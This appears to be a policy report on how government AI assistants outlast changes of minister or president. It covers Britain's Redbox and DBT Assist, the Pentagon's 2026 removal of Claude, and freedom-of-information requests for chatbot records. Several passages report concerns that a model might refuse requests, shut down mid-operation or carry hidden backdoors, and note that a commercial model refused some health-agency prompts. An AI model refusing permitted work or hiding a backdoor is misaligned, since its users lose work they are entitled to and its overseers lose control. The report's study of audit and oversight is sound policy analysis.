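|---|---|---|---|
| Redbox | Closed in December 2025 | The government, which already had similar Microsoft tools | Starmer |
| Copilot | Spread after trials | Individual departments | Starmer |
| DBT Assist | Continued in the successor department | No announced decision | Burnham |
| Science department | Abolished in July 2026 | Burnham | Burnham |
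| Guidance on using AI | Rewritten in October 2026 | The AI minister | Burnham |

Starmer's government named one set of AI projects after his office. In June 2026, about six weeks before he was replaced, the Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026) said that the programme was entering its next phase and that the prime minister expected departments to move quickly. Because the title referred to the office and not to Starmer, Burnham could take over the programme without renaming it, which would have been harder with a title like "Ciucă's honorary adviser".

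Ministers under Burnham have pushed for more AI. In late September the government advised civil servants to use AI only when necessary, keep prompts short and choose smaller models to save energy and money. It also told them they didn't need to thank chatbots. About a week later, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had the advice rewritten because it didn't reflect ministers' ambitions. The new version instead stresses checking the output for errors and bias, and tells officials that they are responsible for anything they produce with AI (Koopman, 2026, *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants*).

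The original advice could have greatly affected the drafts ministers receive, because it encouraged thousands of officials to use lighter models such as Gemini Flash. Narayan's intervention shows that a minister can change a default like this quickly. But newspapers had mocked this advice, and he is much less likely to hear about an instruction inside DBT Assist.

### A speech draft on a train

On 13 November 2026, a passenger on a train to Cardiff photographed a member of Burnham's staff apparently using ChatGPT to work on a speech. The Mail on Sunday published the pictures and reported that the aide had wanted ideas to make the speech more emotive. Downing Street said that the aide had asked for comments on a finished draft, that the prime minister wrote most of his own speeches, and that this one included none of the chatbot's suggestions (EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT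 Feedback on Speech Draft*).

If Downing Street was right, ChatGPT had no influence on the speech. Checking this would require the draft, the ChatGPT conversation and the speech as delivered, but only the delivered speech is public. Journalists have, however, obtained one minister's ChatGPT history by requesting it, as a later section explains. The October advice tells officials to use their departments' systems for government work. Burnham was speaking to Welsh Labour, so his aide may have been doing party work, which the advice wouldn't cover.

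The episode matters mainly because it shows that Burnham's staff could use ChatGPT without anyone appointing it or transferring it from Starmer's staff. The Cabinet Office had banned it in early 2025, according to the Redbox record, but an aide could still open it on a train. Because so many people already use such assistants, a new leader's team will often keep using them in office, and the department's records will not show it.

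### Who answers for the decision

Three days before the train journey, Antonia Romeo, who holds Hankey's old post of cabinet secretary, lectured at the London School of Economics with Burnham in the audience. In *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service*, Romeo (2026) described the Carltona principle, from a 1943 court case, as the core principle under which the civil service still operates. Under this principle, a decision that an official makes on a minister's behalf is legally the minister's own.

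For the bus grant, this means the minister answers for the renewal even if an official approved it in her name and the assistant wrote the paper. The October advice makes the official responsible for using the assistant. Neither rule makes the assistant responsible, which seems right, since Parliament cannot usefully question it. But the arrangement depends on an official actually considering the paper. The Carltona principle concerns officials, and it does not obviously cover a decision that software makes without an official.

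Turnover makes responsibility a weaker safeguard. Suppose someone challenges the bus grant two years later, when the minister has moved on and the official who checked the assistant's draft works in another department. The new minister has to defend a decision she did not make. She may well ask the assistant why the grant was renewed, and its answer would come from a paper it had drafted itself.

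Romeo will also be responsible for how widely civil servants use these tools. Hill (2026) notes in *Eight ways the Cabinet Secretary could fix Whitehall* that, nine months into the job, she was already serving her second prime minister and had just added leading the adoption of AI to her published objectives. AI ministers may change while the official responsible for adoption stays. That could give the tools a steadier sponsor than Ion had, although it also gives ministers one person to hold to account if the tools cause trouble.

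### Formal status or daily use?

Daily use seems to help an AI adviser survive a change of leader more than formal status does. Ion had a title but no known place in officials' work, and it did not visibly outlast Ciucă. DBT Assist outlasted its department despite having no title. A plausible reason is that a new leader can let an honorary adviser lapse by doing nothing, but has to act to stop officials using a tool they rely on, and then has to find another way of getting the work done.

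When many officials use an AI assistant, their reliance on that kind of advice is more likely to last than the assistant itself. Redbox had thousands of users and closed anyway, because Copilot could do the same job and the government was already paying for it. The officials who switched could carry on asking for summaries and redrafts, and accepting or correcting them. A minister may not have noticed the change, even though it replaced the software, the supplier and perhaps the model used to prepare her papers.

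Formal status may matter more when the adviser is unpopular. A cabinet seat could keep the UAE's system in meetings even if the members would prefer not to have it there. But a title also makes an adviser conspicuous, and a new leader who wants a break with the past will look for conspicuous things to abolish. Burnham closed a whole department on his first day, but he could not have objected to DBT Assist's checker without knowing about it.

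This evidence comes from very few cases. Ion had launched only fifteen weeks before Ciucă left, and better software might have stayed in use under Ciolacu. Britain's Redbox survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government before many people used it, so enthusiasm for AI among ministers of both parties must explain part of its survival. The more widely used tools have been through only a handover within the Labour Party, to a government that wanted officials to use them more. None of these leaders tried to remove an assistant that officials depended on.

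## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

On 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the US military to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, within six months. By then analysts relied on it and contractors had built software around it. Removing it took a little over seven months.

Claude had already remained in use through one change of leadership. American defence and intelligence agencies began using it in 2024, under President Joe Biden. Trump's officials then expanded its role and in July 2025 signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The leaders who removed Claude had inherited it and made the military more dependent on it.

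### A quarrel over terms

Anthropic's contract barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and could not see what the Pentagon asked the model. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead, and in January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

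The Pentagon's main argument was that soldiers and elected leaders should decide how to use a weapon or tool, within the law. A senior official told reporters that it was often unclear what counted as mass surveillance or full autonomy, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate each use with a company (Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026)). Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the Pentagon could call them when it needed an exception. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* added that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

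Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate how much AI could reveal about Americans from surveillance data. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

Each side had a reasonable position on the contract, and the department could have bought from someone else. Hegseth went further and declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label the government normally keeps for companies tied to foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to end all business with it. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology* that Trump ordered civilian agencies to stop using Claude at once, but gave the Pentagon six months because the technology was already part of military platforms.

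The dispute was over what a developer could forbid by contract. Nobody had shown that Claude's answers were steering military decisions. In a memo justifying the label, Michael warned that the model might contain "hidden biases or backdoors", but the government later conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other model whose workings are opaque. The removal can therefore show how hard it is to remove an embedded assistant, but not whether leaders would notice one that was influencing them.

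### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company challenged him in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public.

The other case, under the second law, section 4713 of title 41 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026), went to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court refused to pause the designation. It considered possible financial harm to one company less important than keeping judges out of military purchasing during a war (MeriTalk), as the United States was then fighting Iran. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that overly constrained models might shut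 down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

The evidence in California makes a sudden shutdown look unlikely, because nobody disputed that Anthropic could not access, change or switch off a model once the military had installed it. But a model can refuse a request because of how its developer trained it. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The Pentagon could test for refusals before installing a model, though no test would cover every request that might come up in a war.

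The Washington ruling governs such designations nationwide, according to 17 former national security officials who asked the full court in October to reconsider it (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider…*). The split between the courts had limited effect on the removal itself. Lin's August order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*), and neither court required the military to keep it. But the lawsuits gave people who liked Claude a reason to think it might come back.

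### What people had built on it

Claude was the first advanced language model on the military's classified networks. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, said the department used it more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It worked on top of existing software, summarised information and could not fire a weapon (Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). Analysts used it to sort satellite images and drone video and to help identify possible targets. It was therefore an adviser in this report's sense, although its advice could concern whom to attack.

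A person close to Palantir, the company that hosted Claude on secure networks, told Scientific American that replacing one model with another was simple. Most of the work lay in replacing the tools built around the model. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which supplies intelligence analysis and helps select targets, contained many prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) that people had written with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to a Reuters report in Air Force Times, Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, and military developers expected to lose the agents they had made to search large amounts of data.

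### Seven months

Civilian agencies acted within days. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. On 2 March the health department told staff to find out what depended on Claude and what might replace it, so at least one agency ordered its removal before knowing what removal would involve. Some contractors were just as quick. An investor in defence start-ups said ten of its companies had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it (Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*).

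The military took much longer. On 5 March its chief information officer told every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said it would take more than a month to start moving the operations in Iran to another system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Joe Saunders, who runs a company that supplies the government, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

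The removal progressed unevenly. By 20 March the Marine Corps had decided not to use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). Elsewhere, staff who had lost Claude were searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel, while others put off replacing it because they were still using it to build new workflows. In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

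On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all the work on Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He did not say what the 90% was a percentage of. If he was counting systems, the remaining 10% could have included the ones people used most.

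The Pentagon confirmed in early October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean article on the BBC's 5 October report, attributed the missed deadline to the number of systems that contained Claude. Several people told the BBC that the military kept using Claude until the start of October, including for operations against Iran, according to *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk.

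That is hard to reconcile with Michael's statement about Maven, because Maven's purpose is to sort images and find targets in a war. Both accounts could be true if analysts were using Claude in other systems, or if Maven's main functions had stopped using Claude but a few older workflows had not. Michael had a reason to make the removal sound nearly finished, while people who disliked it had a reason to stress how long it took. Logs of which model answered each request would settle the question, but the department has not published any.

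### Why staff held on

People resisted the removal for at least four reasons, and each would respond to a different remedy.

Many thought Claude was better than the alternatives. One contractor complained in March that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. A better rival would make Claude easier to replace, and one may have arrived within months. Michael claimed in September that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much more than Claude and found Grok faster than both. He was not neutral, but rival models had improved since March.

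Others had put work into Claude that they did not want to lose. Such work is the core of removal cost, as defined earlier, and it grows with use because each new workflow would have to be rebuilt. Staff who delayed in order to finish more workflows made the eventual move harder.

Certification slowed the removal regardless of what anyone thought of Claude. Kahn said even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. Security reviews exist for good reasons, but they favour products that have already passed them.

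Some people expected the order not to last. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay the phase-out, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. Contractors wondered whether to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. An official who expects a minister to leave soon could delay any unpopular instruction for the same reason, so turnover may make an assistant harder to remove.

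All of these reasons could hold even if Claude had never influenced anybody's views about policy or war, or done anything to protect its own position. People might have resisted losing a good spreadsheet program too. But the difficulty of removing a system can still protect influence that it has for other reasons. If Claude's summaries were biased, analysts would have kept reading them for seven months after the president ordered the military to stop.

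The estimate of 12 to 18 months was too long for the department as a whole. Saunders may have been thinking of an entirely new system, which needs more checks than a new model inside an approved system, or officials may have rushed the reviews. No one seems to have published the total cost or an estimate of how the military's work suffered in the meantime.

A transport minister would probably find removal easier in some ways, because she would not need clearance for classified networks and nobody would be using her assistant in a war. It would probably be harder in other ways, because Hegseth had the president's public support, rival companies eager for the contract and staff who feared for their jobs if they disobeyed, and a junior minister who may be gone in a year can't count on those advantages. One official said people complied because "no one wants to end their career over this".

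### What the next models inherited

Claude's departure left many of the other parts of the assistant in place, though evidence about what happened to them is patchy.

| Built up around Claude | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Data and documents | Stayed in the systems that held them |
| Maven's prompts and workflows | Palantir expected to rebuild parts; how much it reused is unknown |
| Agents made by staff | Developers expected to lose them |
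| Software written with Claude Code | No known general order to replace it |
| Knowledge of Claude's typical mistakes | Mostly lost its value |
| The habit of consulting an AI model | Continued with other models |

Software could be the most durable thing Claude leaves behind. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, published by the law firm Wiley, government lawyers told the California court that the designation under the first law would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system. The department could still forbid this separately. Unless it does, code that Claude wrote may keep running in places where nobody can consult Claude.

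Habits carried over too, and at least one became stricter. In September an official told Vincent that staff had to run any work through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office. That rule applies to whichever model is available, so replacing the model would not end it. Another official missed what Claude could do outside government. At home, with a paid subscription, this person could finish in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, where the AI portal could not run agents or read email. The gap reflects the portal's missing features more than differences between the models.

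Staff could carry everything over to the new model except their experience of when to distrust Claude's answers. Kahn worried that automation bias might rise slightly just after the change, because people would look for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. If so, replacing a model removes its errors but temporarily makes the new model's errors harder to catch.

### When models change faster than ministers

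The strongest objection to the idea that AI advisers could accumulate influence is that no model stays in use long enough. A single minister may now see several models replaced, whereas Hankey served five prime ministers. Even at the Pentagon, suppliers replaced the old Claude model completely instead of updating it gradually like ordinary software. The department and its cloud providers tested the new model first, and whatever the old one had in its weights was removed with it.

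This prevents any one model from gaining more and more influence over a series of leaders. It is less effective against influence that builds up around the models. How much of that influence builds up depends on the share that survives each replacement. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a department gets a new model every six months and each minister stays for two years. While each model is in use, staff create ten new routines around it, such as standing prompts, templates and automated checks. The table gives the number of routines in use when each minister leaves.

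| Share of routines kept at each replacement | First minister | Second minister | Third minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| 80% | 30 | 42 | 47 |
| 95% | 37 | 67 | 92 |

If a share *k* survives each replacement, the number after *n* models is 10 × (1 − *k*ⁿ) / (1 − *k*), which levels off at 10 / (1 − *k*). The objection holds for the first row and nearly holds for the second, where growth stops almost immediately. In the last row, the total is still rising under the third minister, even after twelve models have been replaced.

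As with the inherited defaults, more routines would not necessarily change more decisions. We also can't tell from the Pentagon's experience which row is realistic, because the loss of the agents suggests a low share while the survival of the code suggests a high one. A department that moves to a new version from the same supplier would probably keep more than the Pentagon did, because the new version is meant to work with the same software.

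The objection also depends on a new model having different leanings from the old one. Successive models from one developer may share training data and methods, so they could share leanings too. Switching developers is more likely to change them, but in the budget experiment described earlier, models from different companies all gave housing far more than governments do. Ministers could therefore get advice that leans the same way from a series of unrelated models, even if no routine carried the leaning from one model to the next.

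### Keeping a second supplier

Michael concluded that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, regardless of any dispute with Anthropic, because a different company seems to take the lead every month. The department now has several models. On 31 August it added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its portal for unclassified work, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

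A second supplier saves the most time if its model has already passed the security reviews. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the February order, yet the department was still testing replacements in June. By contrast, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that the defence manufacturer Lockheed Martin expected little disruption because no part of its work depended on a single company's models. Lockheed Martin had not finished switching when it made that prediction, so the prediction may have been optimistic.

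Having three models does not help much if all the prompts and tests work with only one. It also does not reduce dependence on the platform the models run on. Palantir's contracts related to Maven, which could be worth more than $1 billion, continued while the models changed. A choice of models inside Maven would do little to help a future defence secretary who wanted to replace Palantir.

American purchasing rules already address part of the problem. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies, in memorandum M-25-22, to protect themselves against dependence on one AI supplier. Their contracts should cover knowledge transfer, the portability of data and models, and clear pricing. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, so it would not have governed Claude's use in Maven. It could make removal cheaper for a civilian department if officials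 insist on these terms before they sign, while the supplier still wants the contract.

Besides the documents, such terms should cover the standing instructions, prompts and workflows, because the Pentagon's contractors had to rebuild these. They should also set out what help the supplier must give during a handover. Amodei offered that help voluntarily, and Trump threatened Anthropic with criminal consequences if it did not provide it, but neither would have been necessary if the contract had already required it.

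No contract can preserve the staff's ability to work without AI. A department could test how much of that ability remains by having one team use a different model for a week, then no model for a week. If the team's bus grant paper is late but otherwise sound, the minister will know that she can safely cancel the contract. If nobody on the team can find out why the grant exists, she will have discovered the problem before a dispute with the supplier exposes it.

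## What records an auditor can obtain

An auditor needs records to learn what an assistant contributed to a team's past decisions, because having the team work without it for a week would show only how much they depend on it. Governments have released very few such records. The best known came from a journalist's request to see one British minister's conversations with ChatGPT.

### Seven questions to ChatGPT

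Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had said publicly that he used ChatGPT in his job. On 14 January 2025, Chris Stokel-Walker of New Scientist asked Kyle's department for the full history of his ChatGPT account under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives people a right to see information that public bodies hold. According to The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?*, earlier requests for politicians' search histories had failed on the grounds that a search produces no new information. A chatbot's answer is new text, so that argument did not protect it.

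DSIT's *Response* (2025) refused this first request. The history mixed personal and official conversations, and the department counted only the official ones as information it held. To separate them, staff would have had to work through a file of metadata (data about each exchange). The department estimated that this would take more than 24 hours, the limit beyond which the law lets it refuse on cost grounds. It offered to provide plain text from a simpler file instead, and the same day it received a request that repeated the offer's exact wording.

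On 11 March DSIT released seven questions and their answers. Kyle had asked which podcasts to appear on and which of them had the most listeners. He had also asked twice what digital inclusion meant, and asked for simple explanations of antimatter and quantum physics. The only question close to policy was why small and medium-sized businesses were slow to adopt AI. ChatGPT's answer listed ten causes, including a lack of government support, and suggested remedies such as grants and training programmes.

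The release has no dates, so an auditor cannot use it to tell whether the department's plans for small businesses changed after Kyle read that answer. It also omits the model version and any account settings, which would probably have been in the metadata file. The cheaper request produced text that newspapers could quote, but it is of little use for measuring influence.

### How later requests fared

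DSIT's answers to two later requests from other people, both published on 10 April 2025, are hard to reconcile. In one, DSIT stated that its other ministers had not used ChatGPT in an official capacity. The other request named four of those ministers and covered all generative AI systems. DSIT confirmed that it held information within the scope of that request, but refused it as vexatious because the volume would impose a "grossly oppressive burden". The ministers may have used a different chatbot. Alternatively, the search may have included ordinary emails, since DSIT suggested narrowing the request to a particular subject line. DSIT refused a third request, for any minister's chatbot records with dates and times, on cost grounds and did not establish whether it held any.

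A reply that reports no use can also leave out part of the period or some of the devices an auditor asks about. The Scottish Government's *Scottish Ministers usage of ChatGPT* (2025) reports no logged visits to ChatGPT by ministers on government devices. The request went back to the start of 2024, but the government kept access logs for only six months, so when it replied in April 2025 it could have checked back only to about October 2024. It had no logs for ministers' own phones.

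In Britain, Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026) reports that neither Liz Kendall, who succeeded Kyle, nor Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had used a chatbot for ministerial work since taking office in September 2025. A government spokesperson added that AI tools supported the work ministers directed. So a minister's chat history could be empty even if officials used AI to draft every paper she read. An auditor would then learn more from the officials' chat histories.

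Someone in New Zealand asked the Public Service Commission for all the Copilot and ChatGPT conversations of staff who had contributed to advice on AI for a minister during one week in May 2026. The commission's *Official Information Request* (2026) shows that it refused because it had sent the minister no such advice that week. It therefore did not have to decide whether to release the conversations behind a real briefing.

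A British department would have a strong legal argument for withholding the prompts, because the Freedom of Information Act has an exemption for the formulation of government policy. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the Act, decided that the Home Office could use this exemption to withhold an evaluation of AI tools for processing asylum claims. The decision, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), also allowed the Home Office to withhold the evaluation as information received in confidence. If the policy exemption can cover an evaluation of a tool, it could plausibly cover the prompts behind a paper on the rural bus grant, at least until the minister has decided. The argument for withholding Kyle's questions about podcasts was weaker.

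### Registers of tools

Governments also publish lists of the AI systems they use. In Britain, public bodies fill in a form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), that describes a tool, its purpose and how it works. The government made this compulsory for departments in February 2024, but the list had only 33 entries by January 2025. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the House of Commons, warned in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that slow progress on transparency was jeopardising public trust. It asked the department responsible to report back on compliance within six months.

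The register has since grown, passing 70 entries in May 2025, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. By the end of that year, it adds, departments had published records for every relevant tool they had identified by March. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's website, put the total at 125 in spring 2026. The highest published count is 136 records from 73 public bodies, in Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*.

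Nobody can say what share of the government's tools this represents. Ian Murray, a technology minister, told Parliament in February 2026 that no single mandatory system counted them all. The standard is policy rather than law. According to Murray's *Government Departments* (2026), central government enforces it partly through spending controls that require teams to promise a record before they receive money for a tool. That check may miss an assistant that is added to software a department has already bought, as Copilot was in some departments.

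The register's scope is a more serious gap for an influence audit. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires departments to record tools that interact directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about particular people or organisations. Departments normally need not record models that support broad policy-making. The policy also excludes officials' occasional use of Copilot to transcribe and summarise meetings, but it includes tools that summarise the public's replies to a consultation. So Consult belongs on the register, while an assistant that drafts options for a minister's decision may not.

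Several departments have voluntarily recorded such tools. *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, the register's search page, lists a tool that drafts replies to letters and another that produces first drafts for government press officers. Redbox and the trade department's version of it also had entries. These records describe each tool as a whole, so an auditor can learn that officials had an assistant and what it was for, but not whether anyone used it on the bus grant.

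The American inventories described earlier have the same limit. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, tells civilian agencies to list their AI uses at least once a year and publish the list. An entry might describe "drafting support for policy staff" and name the supplier. The memorandum exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from this duty, so the inventory would not have included Claude's work in Maven. For high-impact uses, agencies must also test the system before using it, assess its effects and monitor it. These steps could produce useful documents for an auditor, but whether a drafting assistant counts as high-impact depends on how the agency applies the "principal basis" test.

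### Archive rules and logging duties

The clearest British rule on individual conversations comes from the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Its *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* states that when staff use AI for work, the prompts and answers fall under the Freedom of Information Act if the authority holds them. If a request covers past conversations that the tool has kept, staff must search for them. Staff should also move official information from the tool into the organisation's records system and decide how long to keep it.

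The central version of Redbox deleted conversations, after which a search could find them only if an official had copied them elsewhere. The trade department's version kept everything. Both approaches were compatible with the Freedom of Information Act, which gives access to records that exist but doesn't require a department to keep conversations for a future auditor.

The US Federal Records Act covers recorded information, in any format, that a federal agency makes or receives in its public business and that is worth preserving as evidence of its decisions and activities. A prompt can meet that definition. But the regulations require staff to keep a working draft only if its author circulated it for official purposes and it adds something unique to an understanding of the decision. If an official asks an assistant for a draft, rewrites half of it alone and circulates the result, staff probably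 have to keep the circulated version but not the assistant's original. An auditor would need both to see what the official changed.

Of these regimes, only the European Union's requires automatic logs. Under its AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events throughout its life, and both the company that provides the system and the organisation that uses it must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The high-risk list includes systems that judge whether people qualify for public benefits, and some used in policing, asylum and the courts. It does not include assistants that draft policy papers for ministers. The logging duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, for systems on this list, to December 2027 at the latest.

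Six months of logs would be too little even if the duties covered policy advice. An auditor who wants to see whether an assistant's influence grew across three secretaries of state of average tenure needs more than six years of records. A six-month log would usually cover at most the last few weeks of the previous minister's tenure, and often none of it.

### What one paper would need

Suppose that in March the minister signed the paper that recommended renewing the bus grant, and two years later an auditor has to find out how the assistant affected the paper.

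An auditor would naturally ask for the signed paper and the assistant's first answer. If they are nearly identical, the official changed little. But the official may have asked four times and kept the fourth answer, so the auditor also needs the rejected drafts and every prompt. A prompt such as "make a stronger case for renewal" would mean that the official, not the assistant, had chosen the direction. The auditor also needs a record of changes made by hand. If the official added the 40 villages and a colleague later deleted them, the assistant was not responsible for the omission.

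To find out why the assistant recommended renewal, the auditor needs the conversation and the operator's standing instructions in effect that day, in case they included an instruction to follow existing policy. The auditor also needs the list of documents the search returned, which may show that five of the seven came from the same official in 2019. The list must identify the exact version of each document, because staff may have edited or deleted some since. If the system had saved notes about the last minister's preferences, the auditor needs the notes it used.

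An auditor who knows which model version was used can rerun a request if the supplier still offers that version, though after two years it probably won't. Language models can also generate different text from the same request, so a rerun can't replace a saved copy of the original output.

The table shows how far existing rules cover each item. It leaves out the EU AI Act, which requires none of them for this kind of assistant. The Act requires high-risk systems to log events, but it does not list these items individually.

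| Record | British information law and guidance | US federal records law | ATRS and US inventories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Available only if held | No specific rule | At most a description of the tool |
| Operator's instructions | Available only if held | No specific rule | At most a summary |
| List of documents the search returned | Available only if held | No specific rule | No |
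| Saved memory used | Available only if held | No specific rule | No |
| Prompts | Should go into official records | Keep if evidence of the decision | No |
| Outputs, including rejected drafts | Should go into official records | Keep if evidence; private drafts often exempt | No |
| Human edits | Available only if held | Keep if circulated and informative | No |
| Final decision | Yes, as an ordinary record | Yes | No |

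The rules are weakest on the items in the first four rows, which an auditor needs to tell a lean in the model from one in the old papers or the instructions. Departments could fill that gap fairly easily, because the software already has to assemble all this material before sending a request to the model. It could save a copy under a reference number and put the same number on the paper. Without that number, an auditor would have to ask for a week of conversations from everyone who might have contributed, as the person in New Zealand did.

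### Candour, secrets and volume

Officials might stop asking candid or basic questions if they knew somebody could read them later, but there is little direct evidence of this. Kendall told the BBC that she used AI personally rather than at work, but neither she nor Narayan held their posts before the Kyle release, so their habits are not evidence that the release changed anything. They may simply have had officials to draft for them.

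If candour did suffer, people would probably not stop using AI, but they could move to an account the department does not control, as Burnham's aide may have done on the train to Cardiff. A strict logging rule could then leave the auditor with a record of only the routine questions. This is a good reason to limit who reads the log and to replace users' names with codes. An auditor of influence needs to establish what the assistant contributed to a decision, but seldom needs to know which official asked a basic question. Hankey's minutes protected ministers in a similar way by leaving out who had said what.

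Logs can expose sensitive information as well as cause embarrassment. An official might paste in a company's confidential bid, a disabled passenger's complaint or legal advice on a case the government expects to lose. Kyle's account mixed private and official use, and so will many others. Keeping all of it for six years would also attract hackers and create a collection that someone could misuse much as Hoover did his private files. A department could reduce the risk by keeping full records only for papers that go to a minister for decision, and deleting everything else after a few months. It would then lose the early conversations in which officials settled which ideas were worth a paper. Any retention rule involves some trade-off between limiting these risks and preserving evidence for an auditor.

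The volume of records also limits what an auditor can review. If 6,000 officials, roughly the number who used Redbox, each made ten requests on each of 220 working days, they would produce 13.2 million exchanges a year. An auditor who spent two minutes on each would need 440,000 hours, or about 267 people working full-time for a year. The 24 hours of work that the Freedom of Information Act allows would cover 720 exchanges, about three and a half months of one official's use. These rates are invented, but volume may help explain why broad requests for chatbot records keep failing.

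With reference numbers, an auditor could start with a sample of decisions instead. The bus grant paper might have 30 exchanges linked to it, which one person could read in an hour. An AI tool could help search the rest, but the auditor would then be relying on one assistant to choose the evidence about another, and should check some of the records it didn't select.

### Who may open the log

Most of these objections are to publication, which an influence audit doesn't require. The department could seal the log so that nobody reads it in the ordinary course of work. When the system saves a record, it can calculate a *hash*, a short code derived from the contents, and send it to an outside body. Any later change to the record would produce a different hash, so the outside body could detect tampering without seeing any prompts. The outside body would also need to compare the number of records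 with the supplier's bills or the network's traffic to detect conversations that the system never saved.

Inspectors could open the sealed records for a stated purpose. Britain's National Audit Office, which audits departments on Parliament's behalf, already has a legal right to the documents it reasonably needs. The law bars it from questioning the merits of policy objectives, but it could report that the assistant had left out the alternatives without judging whether renewing the bus grant was wise. Other people would have to trust its summary. To make that easier, it could publish its method and the number of papers affected, much as the Dutch planning bureau could publish the number of revisions parties made without naming the parties.

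Delayed release would eventually let historians check the inspectors' work. British departments normally transfer records selected for permanent preservation to the National Archives within 20 years of their creation. By then the minister would have had perhaps eight or nine successors, so delayed release could supplement inspection but would be a poor replacement for it.

### When the minister leaves

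Kyle left the technology department in September 2025, and Burnham abolished the department ten months later. Anyone who now wanted the dates missing from the release would first have to find out who had them. The export came from OpenAI through Kyle's account, which he could have closed or taken with him. One of the department's successors may have inherited a copy of the export. When a department runs its own assistant, a contractor may hold the logs, and they could disappear when the contract ends. The contract should therefore require the contractor to hand over the logs before deleting its own copy.

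It is less clear whether the next minister may read the prompts. The British convention on a previous government's papers stops ministers' rivals from searching their files for embarrassing advice, and prompts would contain a lot of it. But the convention presumably would not have stopped Burnham's ministers from reading the prompts of Starmer's ministers, because both governments were Labour.

The United States settled a similar question for presidents after a dispute over who owned Richard Nixon's papers and tapes. The Presidential Records Act of 1978 made a president's official records public property and required their transfer to the National Archives at the end of the term. It allowed confidential advice to stay closed to the public for up to 12 years. A sitting president could still obtain a predecessor's records if current business required them and the information was not available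 elsewhere.

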